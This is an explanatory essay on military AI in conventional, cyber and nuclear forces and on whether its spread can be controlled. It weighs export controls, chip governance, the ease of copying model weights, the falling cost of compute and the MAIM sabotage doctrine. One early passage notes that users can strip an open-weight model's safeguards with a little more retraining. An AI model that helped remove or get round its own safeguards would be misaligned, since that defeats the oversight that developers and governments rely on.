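# AI in conventional, cyber and nuclear forces, and the limits of controlling its spread

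## What military AI consists of, and what it means to control its spread

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to find targets, steer weapons, break into or defend computer networks, and sort intelligence. Developers train it on examples instead of writing out every rule. It has uses in conventional, cyber and nuclear forces, but only as part of other systems. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, compares it to electricity and stresses that it is "not a military capability in itself".

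Anyone who wants to control the spread of military AI has to ask which part of it to control. Some parts are files that a person can copy in minutes and send over a network, while others are physical objects that have to be manufactured and transported.

### The parts of an AI capability

An algorithm is a procedure for a computer to follow, and the most important algorithms in modern AI are procedures for learning from examples. Developers usually share the basic ones openly because almost every AI system needs them, according to Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Leading companies keep some refinements secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a study of how states might police limits on AI development, counts these trade secrets among the things worth guarding.

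Training data are the examples a model learns from. For military purposes they can be scarce, since few people have thousands of labelled pictures of an enemy warship. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes one such collection, a data set of Chinese origin called Zhousidun, built to train a model to pick out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Combat also produces training data. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the firm Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine.

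Training produces model weights, the numbers a model learns from data. The model predicts what an example shows, and the training algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, the weights are saved as a file. Anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model without having the data or paying for the training again.

Specialists use "compute" to mean the computing power, mostly specialised chips, needed to train and run models. Policy writers often group data, algorithms and compute as the "AI triad". A weapon also needs a camera or radar to supply the model with images, and the model has to be installed in a drone, a missile or a command network before it can affect anything outside the computer.

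Russia's Molniya strike drones combine these parts in one weapon. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026), which draws on The New York Times, reports what Ukrainian specialists found in drones that Russia tested over Zaporizhzhia between May and July 2026. The guidance systems contained the Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer module from the American chipmaker Nvidia. The module was unencrypted, so the specialists could read the terrain images and software on it. Developers had trained the software to recognise set categories of object, including petrol station equipment. On 6 July one of these drones flew at a petrol station in the city, and three people died. The specialists concluded that the operators had chosen the area or the target, and that the drone then selected the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks.

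The airframe, the camera and the Nvidia module are physical objects, while the recognition software and the images are files. Governments can at least try to stop the module at a border through sanctions. Finding the module in a weapon does not prove that the files are there too. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reported a Jetson Orin module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71 Monochrome, but said only that this "may indicate" the use of AI.

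### Narrow models and frontier models

The software in the Molniya is a narrow model, built for a single task or a few similar ones. Such models can be very small. Gupta and Reddie estimate that the ones Ukraine's military uses have millions of parameters (the numbers a model learns), about a thousandth as many as the smallest language models. They run on the same Jetson Orin modules, which Gupta and Reddie rate as roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip.

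A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, translate intercepted messages, summarise reports and suggest plans. Building one takes far more resources than training a drone's vision software. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the whole process costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to guide.

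Specialists disagree about whether general or task-specific AI matters more for war. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect general models to change the security landscape most, though they say the boundary is blurring as general systems take over specialised jobs. Their paper comes from OpenAI, which sells general models. Gupta and Reddie think the most consequential military uses are task-specific, such as recognising targets and combining data from several sensors. The drones used in Ukraine support their view where weapons are concerned. The case for general models is stronger in breaking into networks and reading intelligence, which mostly involve code and text.

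A state that cannot train a frontier model may still be able to use one. Hosted access means using a model over the internet while its weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut a user off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall the weights after their release, and that users can remove the model's safeguards with a little more training. A third route is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers to copy its abilities.

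All of these routes involve a lag, which is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its appearance in a model that others can obtain. At the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones.

### What the three kinds of force are for

Conventional forces are the armies, navies and air forces that fight without nuclear weapons. They take and hold ground, control the sea and air, and destroy opposing forces. States use AI in these forces to search more video than their analysts could watch, and to let a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to its pilot.

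Cyber forces break into other states' computer networks to spy or disrupt, and keep intruders out of their own. Much of the work is searching software for flaws and writing programs that exploit them. AI can do this faster and against more targets at once, and defenders can use it to find and repair flaws with the same speed.

Nuclear forces exist chiefly to deter attacks by convincing opponents that they would face ruinous retaliation. A state might use AI to interpret data from its early-warning sensors, support the command network through which leaders would give orders, or look for an opponent's weapons.

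That last use bears on two ideas central to nuclear strategy. Second-strike capability is a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an opponent attacks first. It depends on some weapons surviving, usually by being hidden. Pruet and colleagues note that three NATO countries and Russia treat the difficulty of finding their missile submarines as a pillar of deterrence. Counterforce is an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons, and on the means of commanding them, before they can be used.

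Counterforce is hard because an attack that destroys almost all of its targets still fails. Suppose a state hides ten missile launchers, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. If better search raises the chance for each launcher to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all ten rises to about 90 per cent. This is why nuclear planners worry about software that sorts satellite images, the same software that finds tanks for an army. Lonergan cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that AI could also help weapons stay hidden by improving deception as much as search.

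### Proliferation and export control

Proliferation is the spread of a weapon, or of the means to make it, to states or groups that did not have it. It puts the most pressure on regional rivals, because each has to respond to what the other gains. Regional rivals are nearby states in lasting military competition, such as India and Pakistan.

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons rely on the fact that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large plants that inspectors can visit. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that AI policy usually applies the word "non-proliferation" to them. The paper also applies it to model weights, algorithms and data, which have no plant to inspect.

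Export control, the main legal tool, requires a government licence before a listed item, or an item for a listed use or user, goes to a foreign recipient. Governments list weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, by their technical specifications. Many states take their lists from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use items. A company whose product matches an entry applies for a licence, and officials grant or refuse it after considering who the buyer is, what the buyer means to do with the item and where it might go next.

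No list can cover every item, so governments add rules on end use and end user. Brockmann explains that under these "catch-all" rules, an unlisted item can still need a licence if it is meant for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon or its delivery system, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. The lists cover software and technical information as well as hardware, though states differ on when a trained model meets their legal tests.

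Export controls are hard to enforce on intangible transfers, which are exports with no physical shipment, such as a download, an email or a shared login. Customs officers have nothing to inspect, and Brockmann writes that authorities must instead rely on audits and digital forensics to detect and prove a violation. Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that controls on software and data have historically been far less effective than controls on physical goods.

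The United States has tried to control the spread of both hardware and model weights. In October 2022 it began restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In January 2025 it issued a framework that placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Within four months the Commerce Department announced it would withdraw the framework.

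Then, on 12 June 2026, the department turned to hosted access, telling the developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Foreign users regained access to the more widely used of the two on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot switch off copies that run on weights other people have already downloaded.

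### Where the views divide

The debate over whether anyone can control this spread turns on three questions.

How much AI adds may well differ among conventional, cyber and nuclear forces. A drone unit can count how many of its drones hit something. A cyber unit gains if AI cuts the time between finding a flaw and using it from weeks to hours. For nuclear forces, the test is whether weapons that were safely hidden stay that way, and no one can run that test in peacetime.

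Governments and companies can control chips more easily than model files, because chips are physical objects and files can be copied, but they do not have to stop both. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that an actor who wanted to automate forbidden AI research would in most cases need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model, so denying either would be enough. That reasoning suits frontier models, which need a great deal of compute, but it helps much less with a vision model that runs on a module sold for civilian use. A control that only delays the spread can still count as a success, because it gives defenders time to prepare.

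A state that obtains the software may still lack the capability, because it also needs absorption, which is a military's ability to turn an available technology into working forces through money, data, training, organisation and hardware. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, considers absorption more decisive than the technology itself.

People who think that AI adds a great deal to military power, that its files will get out, and that anyone who has the files gains the capability will conclude that its spread can't be contained. Those who are also alarmed but expect chip controls and secrecy to lengthen the delay before others catch up will want to slow the spread. Those who doubt that most armed forces can make use of what they download expect the software to spread well before the military power does.

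## The view that AI strengthens every kind of force and cannot be contained

The best-known case for this view appears in *The Age of AI* (2021), by Henry Kissinger, US secretary of state during the Cold War; Eric Schmidt, who ran Google; and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They wrote that AI has "the capacity to transform conventional, nuclear, and cyber weapons strategy". They contrasted it with the atomic bomb, for which strategists never found a workable use in war, and expected AI to be "widely acquired, mastered, and employed".

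### One technology in three kinds of force

The authors describe AI as something that enables other activities, so they expect it to affect all three kinds of force together. In conventional war, a program that flies an aircraft or searches for targets usually reacts faster than a person can think. It also follows its own logic, so an opponent may be unable to tell what it will do next or fool it with the usual feints. In cyber conflict, the authors note the paradox that the more a society relies on computers, the more there is for an attacker to break into.

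The argument extends to nuclear forces partly because they are vulnerable to cyberattack. In *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, a review of the book, Gardels reports that its authors want nuclear states to protect their command networks and early-warning sensors against such attacks. If AI makes cyber forces stronger, it also makes those networks less safe. According to Patricia Jaworek of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Schmidt has said that he is not very worried about existing nuclear systems because they still run on floppy disks, which are hard to hack. He expects that protection to disappear as the United States modernises its arsenal.

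American military planning already links different kinds of force. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a US Defense Department strategy, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, that would connect sensors and commanders across all the armed forces and use AI to sort the incoming information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring in nuclear command and communications.

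That is evidence of what planners intend, and the book's evidence for its claim about weapons, which was a forecast in 2021, is also indirect. Its main examples of what AI can do are AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI's help.

The claim that AI cannot be contained rests on how governments have kept military technology apart from civilian technology in the past. Kissinger and colleagues say this was easier when a technology had only military or only civilian uses, was easy for a government to manage, and was set apart by its destructive power. AI could do great damage, but it has uses everywhere and spreads easily. They call AI "no more than lines of code". Most algorithms run on a single computer or a small network, so a government cannot control them by controlling the infrastructure. They allow for some exceptions, mainly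 frontier models, because they need chips.

### How AI compares with nuclear weapons

Kissinger returned to the subject with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023). They say that nuclear weapons took a complex infrastructure to make, and that "the products were physical objects and thus countable". Limits followed where each side could check what the other was doing. They think AI is much harder to check, because the important advances are ideas and its deployment is difficult to observe.

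The comparison is clearer if it is broken into separate properties.

| Property | Nuclear weapons | AI software |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None in the file itself, though large models need advanced chips |
| Visible plants | Enrichment plants and reactors | Large data centres for frontier models, ordinary computers for small ones |
| Cost of a second copy | Another load of uranium or plutonium and another warhead | Almost nothing |
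| Civilian use | Power reactors, mostly with uranium far below weapons grade | Nearly every industry, often with the same model |
| Detectability | Radiation, test explosions, missile silos on satellite images | Few outward signs of what a model can do or who is using it |
| Ease of counting | Warheads, missiles and launchers | No agreed unit, since one file can run as many copies at once |

The number of nuclear states stayed low mainly because enriched uranium and plutonium were scarce, and the states that had them could restrict who else got them. Schmidt, in *Why Kissinger Worried About AI* (2025), points out that the great powers agreed to do this early in the nuclear age, and that AI has "no equivalent mechanism". The high cost of each additional bomb also helped, because a state that obtained one weapon was still far from having an arsenal.

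Civilian nuclear power could have undermined these controls, but inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons material by testing a sample. Most power reactors run on uranium in which about 3 to 5 per cent of the atoms are the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons usually need about 90 per cent. Inspectors have no similar test for software that finds ships in satellite images, because a coastguard and a navy can use the same program.

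Detection and counting mattered more for agreements between states that already had the bomb. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked alike from the outside but carried different warheads, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from them. This gave experts on both sides a physical reading they could check.

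Suppose a treaty banned drones that choose their own targets. A drone with the forbidden software could look the same as one without it, so inspectors would have to examine the code. Even if the owner allowed that, technicians could install different software after the inspectors left. Researchers are trying to predict what an AI model will do from its internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

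Counting weapons also helped each side judge its relative strength. The American and Soviet arsenals together held more than 60,000 weapons at their peaks. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), Kissinger recalled that nuclear technology "was large and could be counted". Gardels argues that reliable tallies helped the two powers reach a rough balance, and that without them each side will prepare for the worst case and build faster. By contrast, Kissinger and colleagues warn, in a passage that Gizmodo quotes, that the owners of an AI weapon may not know exactly how powerful it is.

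The software therefore lacks nearly all the properties that made nuclear controls workable. The hardware used for the largest models partly shares some of them, since it is scarce and housed in large buildings.

Biological weapons may be a closer match. The 1972 treaty banning them still has no formal verification system. Fujimoto and Benz blame the number of private companies involved, the global spread of research skills, and the peaceful uses of most of the technology. All of this applies to AI too, and they expect software to be even harder to verify because it is intangible and changes quickly.

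### Copying a model and moving a centrifuge plant

The cost of a second copy is the property that is easiest to put into numbers. Take a large model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Developers often round each parameter to a 4-bit number, which can take one of 16 values, to make the file smaller. The size of the file is then:

2.8 trillion parameters × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

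A one-gigabit internet line, which many offices and homes can buy, carries a billion bits a second:

11.2 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 11,200 seconds, or about 3.1 hours

A real transfer would take a little longer, because addressing and error checks use some of the line's capacity. The file would also fit on a pocket-sized drive. A narrow model is far easier to move. One with ten million parameters stored at 16 bits each is 160 million bits, which the same line can carry in less than a fifth of a second.

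Moving a centrifuge plant would take months at the least. The plant enriches uranium by passing it as a gas through long chains of fast-spinning machines, often thousands of them. Engineers would have to stop the machines, remove the gas, take apart the pipework, pack and ship delicate equipment, and then rebuild and test everything in a new building. This would involve many people and vehicles, any of which could reveal the move. There would still be only one plant afterwards, whereas three hours of copying produces a second AI model, which the first owner may not know about.

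The calculation covers only the transfer. If a company keeps its weights secret, someone has to steal them first. The recipient also needs computers that can run the model. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it would take about ten just to hold this model. That hardware is expensive, but it costs far less than training the model or building an enrichment plant.

No one needs to steal an open-weight model. Schmidt's example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. He writes that open models let advanced abilities spread "beyond any single nation's control".

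### Restraint before the technology is everywhere

People who hold this view want rivals to start talking early, because governments that cannot keep the technology from one another can still try to agree on how to use it. Kissinger and Allison say that arms control developed over decades, while AI is moving too fast for long negotiations. They want limits in place before states build AI into their security. In 2023 they thought that only the United States and China could train the most sophisticated models, which gave the two governments a short period to set rules. Schmidt said at the 2021 lecture that nuclear doctrine was worked out after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he wanted the conversation about AI to happen before a disaster.

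Kissinger and Allison do not expect a ban to work. They recall that in 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that alone would hold atomic weapons, but the Soviet Union refused and had its own bomb three years later. They conclude from this and similar cases that no great power will give up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. Kissinger and colleagues also reject a halt by the United States and its allies alone, which they say would make the world less balanced rather than more peaceful.

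Their proposals are more modest. They want rivals to explain their doctrines and red lines to each other, and to know "in general terms, what the other is doing". They also want people to keep control of irreversible decisions and have enough time to make them. Schmidt has suggested starting with a "no-surprise" treaty, under which states would not test dangerous systems in secret, because someone might detect the test and react to it.

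The book's call for the major powers to compete "within a framework of verifiable limits" fits badly with the rest of the argument. If nobody can count or inspect AI, it is hard to see how anyone would verify the limits. Fujimoto and Benz discuss another option, confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness without setting ceilings. These need less inspection, but Kissinger acknowledged at the lecture that a state warning its rival about a danger may teach the rival something it had not yet developed.

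The authors do not give up on denial altogether, either. Gardels reports that the book calls for "a systematic nonproliferation effort backed by diplomacy and the threat of force" against newcomers who want AI for unacceptably destructive purposes. In GZERO Media's *We have to control AI before it controls us*, Schmidt also said that the West should stay two generations ahead of China in semiconductors. The unqualified claim that nobody can contain AI therefore goes further than its best-known advocates do. Their case is strongest where they argue that one great power cannot keep the technology from another, but they still think it worth trying to keep the worst uses from weaker actors.

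Others accept much of this argument but are more hopeful about agreements. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, examine why AI is hard to control, but they also set out steps states could take now to improve the chances of later agreements. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, published by the Finnish foreign policy institute FIIA, suggests that the reciprocity that led the Cold War superpowers to agree on reductions could also make the AI race safer. However, nuclear agreements were not guaranteed to last, even though the weapons could be counted. The United States left the intermediate-range missile treaty in 2019, and New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

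### The objection from nuclear history

Nuclear secrets leaked too, yet few states built the bomb. Libya, for example, bought centrifuge designs and parts from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network, but gave up its programme in 2003 without a working enrichment plant. Kissinger and Allison themselves count only nine nuclear-armed states almost eight decades after Hiroshima, and 186 countries that have promised not to join them. On this reading, someone who steals a model, like someone who steals a blueprint, still has to find the hardware, the data and the skilled people.

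The reply is that model weights contain much more of the finished product than a blueprint does. A state with the plans for a bomb still has to produce the uranium or plutonium, which is the slow and expensive part. The slow and expensive part of building a frontier model is training, which a state can skip if it copies the weights.

This reply is stronger for cyber forces than for conventional ones. A cyber unit with the model weights, suitable computers and some skilled operators has most of what it needs. An army that copies target-recognition software must also obtain drones, cameras and trained crews, so much of the objection still holds for conventional forces.

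Many states could have tried to build a nuclear bomb and chose not to. Kissinger and Allison note that the United States promised to protect its allies partly so that they would not want their own arsenals, although Britain and France built them anyway. A similar bargain would be harder to strike over AI, because a country can go without nuclear weapons and still have nuclear power, but going without general-purpose AI would also mean losing its uses in medicine, industry and science. Most states will therefore want the software whatever they think of its military value, and once they have it, their armed forces can use it too.

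## The view that the spread can be slowed, and that delay is worth having

A model file costs almost nothing to copy, but the chips that train a frontier model are scarce, expensive and hard to hide. People who want to slow the spread of AI therefore start with the chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Eric Schmidt also co-wrote *The Age of AI*, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, when the paper was published.

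### Who should go without

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would license sales of high-end chips, track each chip's location, and send inspectors to check. The chips themselves could help, because a chip can estimate its location from signal delays and shut down if it is in the wrong country. Companies would guard the weights of their most advanced models, check who their customers are, and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. Hendrycks and colleagues expect each measure to fail sometimes, so they want several at once.

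They do not expect to keep AI from another superpower. They argue that closing every route for a state's spies could take years and would mean removing the many Chinese nationals who work at American AI companies, which would send that talent abroad. They settle for security that would stop a well-funded terrorist group.

This makes Schmidt's two positions easier to reconcile. *The Age of AI*, which he co-wrote, had already made the same distinction between great powers and dangerous newcomers, and the 2025 paper adds the means of maintaining it. The book and the paper are harder to reconcile on hardware. The book treats models that need a great deal of computing as exceptions, while the paper focuses mainly on them. Both can be right if the book is about software like a drone's vision model and the paper is about frontier models.

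In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants to keep China from getting the millions of chips that he thinks the most powerful models will need. If China gets them, he expects two AI powers, with China able to direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If it does not, he expects the United States and its allies to lead alone, at least for a time. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

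### Why compute is easier to govern than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for controlling compute rather than the other ingredients of AI.

Large amounts of compute are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes, and sits in a building that satellites can photograph. An owner could still hide the cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not reveal what its computers are doing.

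Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it. A chip can also do only so much work at once, so one person's use leaves less capacity for others. Published ideas have neither property. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption method.

Officials can also measure computing power by counting chips and the operations each performs per second, which lets them write rules with a clear threshold. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting that much computing power would cost at least 100 million dollars, far beyond any university laboratory's budget.

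Finally, few firms make AI chips. Nvidia designs more than 90 per cent of the graphics chips in data centres. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. A government with influence over any of these firms can affect the world's supply. Rules on AI chips would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected, because data-centre AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022.

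Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties. They consider a finished model hard to detect and count, so a government has its best chance of controlling it before training ends. They concede that their argument does not cover small specialised models, and give military AI as an example. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Controls on large clusters would miss a model trained with so little compute.

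### How a capability spreads as costs fall

Even a frontier model gets cheaper to reproduce. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of what follows. It has two steps. A developer spends money on chips, and the price of hardware determines how many operations that money buys. The developer then spends the operations on training, and the quality of the algorithms determines how well the finished model performs. In symbols:

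performance = *fₐ*(*fₕ*(investment))

Here *fₕ* converts money into operations and *fₐ* converts operations into performance. Both improve every year, as engineers make better chips and researchers find better training methods. This has two effects:

- **Access effect:** a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it.
- **Performance effect:** a given budget buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders reach new levels first.

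Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three actors who want some "Capability X". At first nobody can afford it. After one round of improvement the largest investor can, after another a mid-sized company can, and eventually an individual can train a model that has it. By then the largest investor has a more capable model.

Suppose that a capability costs one billion dollars to train today, and that the cost falls threefold each year.

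| Years from now | Cost of the same capability | What one billion dollars buys, at today's costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion of training |
| 1 | $333 million | $3 billion |
| 2 | $111 million | $9 billion |
| 3 | $37 million | $27 billion |
| 4 | $12 million | $81 billion |

A government with $100 million to spend would wait just over two years for the capability, and a group with $10 million would wait a little over four years. By then, the developer with $1 billion would be training models that nobody could have afforded to train at the start.

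The threefold rate is an assumption, but past figures come close to it. Pilz and colleagues cite research finding that better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022, while AI chips doubled their performance per dollar about every two years. Together these cut costs by a factor of about 3.6 a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of a little over threefold a year.

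Amodei cites a lower figure from 2020, 1.68 times a year from algorithms alone, and guessed in January 2025 that the rate had risen to about 4. After four years, the billion-dollar capability would still cost about 126 million dollars at the lower rate, but less than 4 million at the higher one. Pruet and colleagues list how these costs will change among their open questions, because it sets the pace at which capabilities spread.

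The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long export controls delay a buyer. If controls triple what the buyer pays for compute, the delay is one year. If the buyer can find smuggled chips at double the normal price, the delay is under eight months. The delay is much longer when the buyer cannot get enough chips at any price, and Amodei's argument relies on this case. He thinks a country can hide a billion dollars' worth of chip purchases but not a hundred billion.

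He also argues that falling costs do not weaken the case for controls, because developers put the savings into training better models, so the leaders need more chips every year. This is a good argument if the aim is to stay ahead of China, since a lead depends on the performance effect. It does not help against a terrorist group that wants one fixed capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, because the access effect brings that capability closer every year, whatever the leaders do.

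Pilz and colleagues point out several ways reality differs from their model. Leading developers have raised their spending much faster than others and now keep many of their algorithms secret, both of which lengthen the lag. Publishing a model's weights ends the lag at once, and stealing them ends it for whoever receives the file. Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, after which more spending improved the leaders' results very little and everyone else could catch up. If software that spots vehicles in drone footage is near such a ceiling, a rich state will lose its lead there too.

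### What defenders can do with the time

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users the "critical period". In that time, the developer can test what the model does and warn the government. The government can tighten control of other things an attacker would need, for instance by having companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. The developer can also use its better model to find and repair software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models.

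Whether a given lag is long enough depends on how quickly the defender can act. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast the Chrome web browser, which is updated often, with power and water systems, whose software can go unpatched for years or decades. Some of those systems cannot stop running for an update, and others use software whose maker has gone out of business. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated a lag of under a year for open-weight models. That is ample time to repair a browser but far too little to renew an electricity grid, so extra months help the grid only if its owners use them to start the work.

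In some fields, extra time may not help defenders much. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable biological model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. The case for denial is strongest in such fields, because defenders cannot count on catching up.

Delay also gives rivals time to negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States helped secure Russia's loose uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed, because neither country wanted terrorists to have them. They think China might guard its AI chips for the same reason. Amodei also argued for delay, telling Axios in an interview reported by Finviz that cutting off China's chip supply would provide "the time and the buffer to deal with these dangers properly". But China may be less willing to help keep chips from others if it has just lost its own supply.

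### Does denial create its own competitors?

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that restricting China's access to chips strengthens its incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. They think building one would be extremely difficult, but if China succeeded, the United States would lose the ability to govern AI through compute, so each restriction puts later ones at risk.

Supporters of controls reply that China is far behind. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that the best Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend series, were much less capable than Nvidia's, and that China might not be able to make enough of them. Chhabra (2025), his colleague at Anthropic, told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Even so, the US government moved in January 2026 to let Nvidia sell its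 H200 processors to China, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that export controls impose real costs and delays, especially in chipmaking equipment, but denies that they can still determine who leads in AI. It notes that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The downloads show that many developers outside China already build on models that no American control can recall, though they don't measure military or even commercial use.

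The objection weakens Amodei's hope of a lasting lead more than it weakens the case for delay. If China needs ten years to build a supply chain, the United States can still use the control during those years. It would lose influence afterwards, and whether the delay is worth that loss depends on how dangerous those ten years are.

### Sabotage as a backstop

Hendrycks and colleagues do not think anyone can deny AI to a superpower, so they rely on a threat. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build an AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project. They might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training run, then launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and bomb it as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this threat already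 exists, because a large data centre is easy to find and very hard to protect. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building it above ground.

This puts them at odds with Amodei, although both want tighter control of chips. They argue that a bid for dominance invites sabotage, and Beijing could see the lead he hopes for as such a bid.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also open to doubt. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas a state that wants to stop an AI project must strike first, based on a guess about what the project will produce. The paper notes that training runs are hard to predict even without interference, which gives a saboteur cover. This unpredictability also makes it hard for the saboteur to judge when to act and whether the attack has worked. A state that guesses wrong may have attacked a nuclear-armed rival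 to stop a commercial chatbot. The paper proposes inspections, an agreed ladder of escalation and remote sites for data centres to reduce that danger, but rivals would have to negotiate at least the first two.

Sabotage may also achieve less than the threat implies. An attack on a data centre destroys chips, but copies of the model's weights may survive elsewhere. Stuxnet, the computer worm cited as a precedent, damaged Iranian centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. The threat also works only against projects large enough to find, and a developer can train a drone's vision software on a few ordinary machines that a rival would struggle to locate.

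## The view that software spreads faster than military power

Chip controls and sabotage do little to stop small vision models from spreading, but some scholars think this matters less than it seems to, because a military can get a model more easily than it can absorb one. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made this point to Pruet and colleagues by comparing a force that cannot absorb AI to someone sitting at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

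### Money and organisation

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former Pentagon official, explains such failures with his adoption-capacity theory. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, two requirements govern how fast a new way of fighting spreads. Financial intensity is the money needed to adopt it, which depends on the price of the hardware and on whether civilian industry already makes the technology. Organisational capital is the capacity to change how a force works. A force needs a lot of it to adopt an innovation that changes what the force sees as its main task, or that threatens the standing of an elite such as an air force's fighter pilots.

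An innovation can require a lot of money but little organisational change, or the reverse. Nuclear weapons are extremely expensive, but a state can add them without reorganising the rest of its forces. Suicide bombing costs little, yet it requires so much organisational change that the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, though al-Qaeda did.

Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both. Britain's Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was the world's best at using battleships and at first wanted aircraft mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could strike on its own, as Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*.

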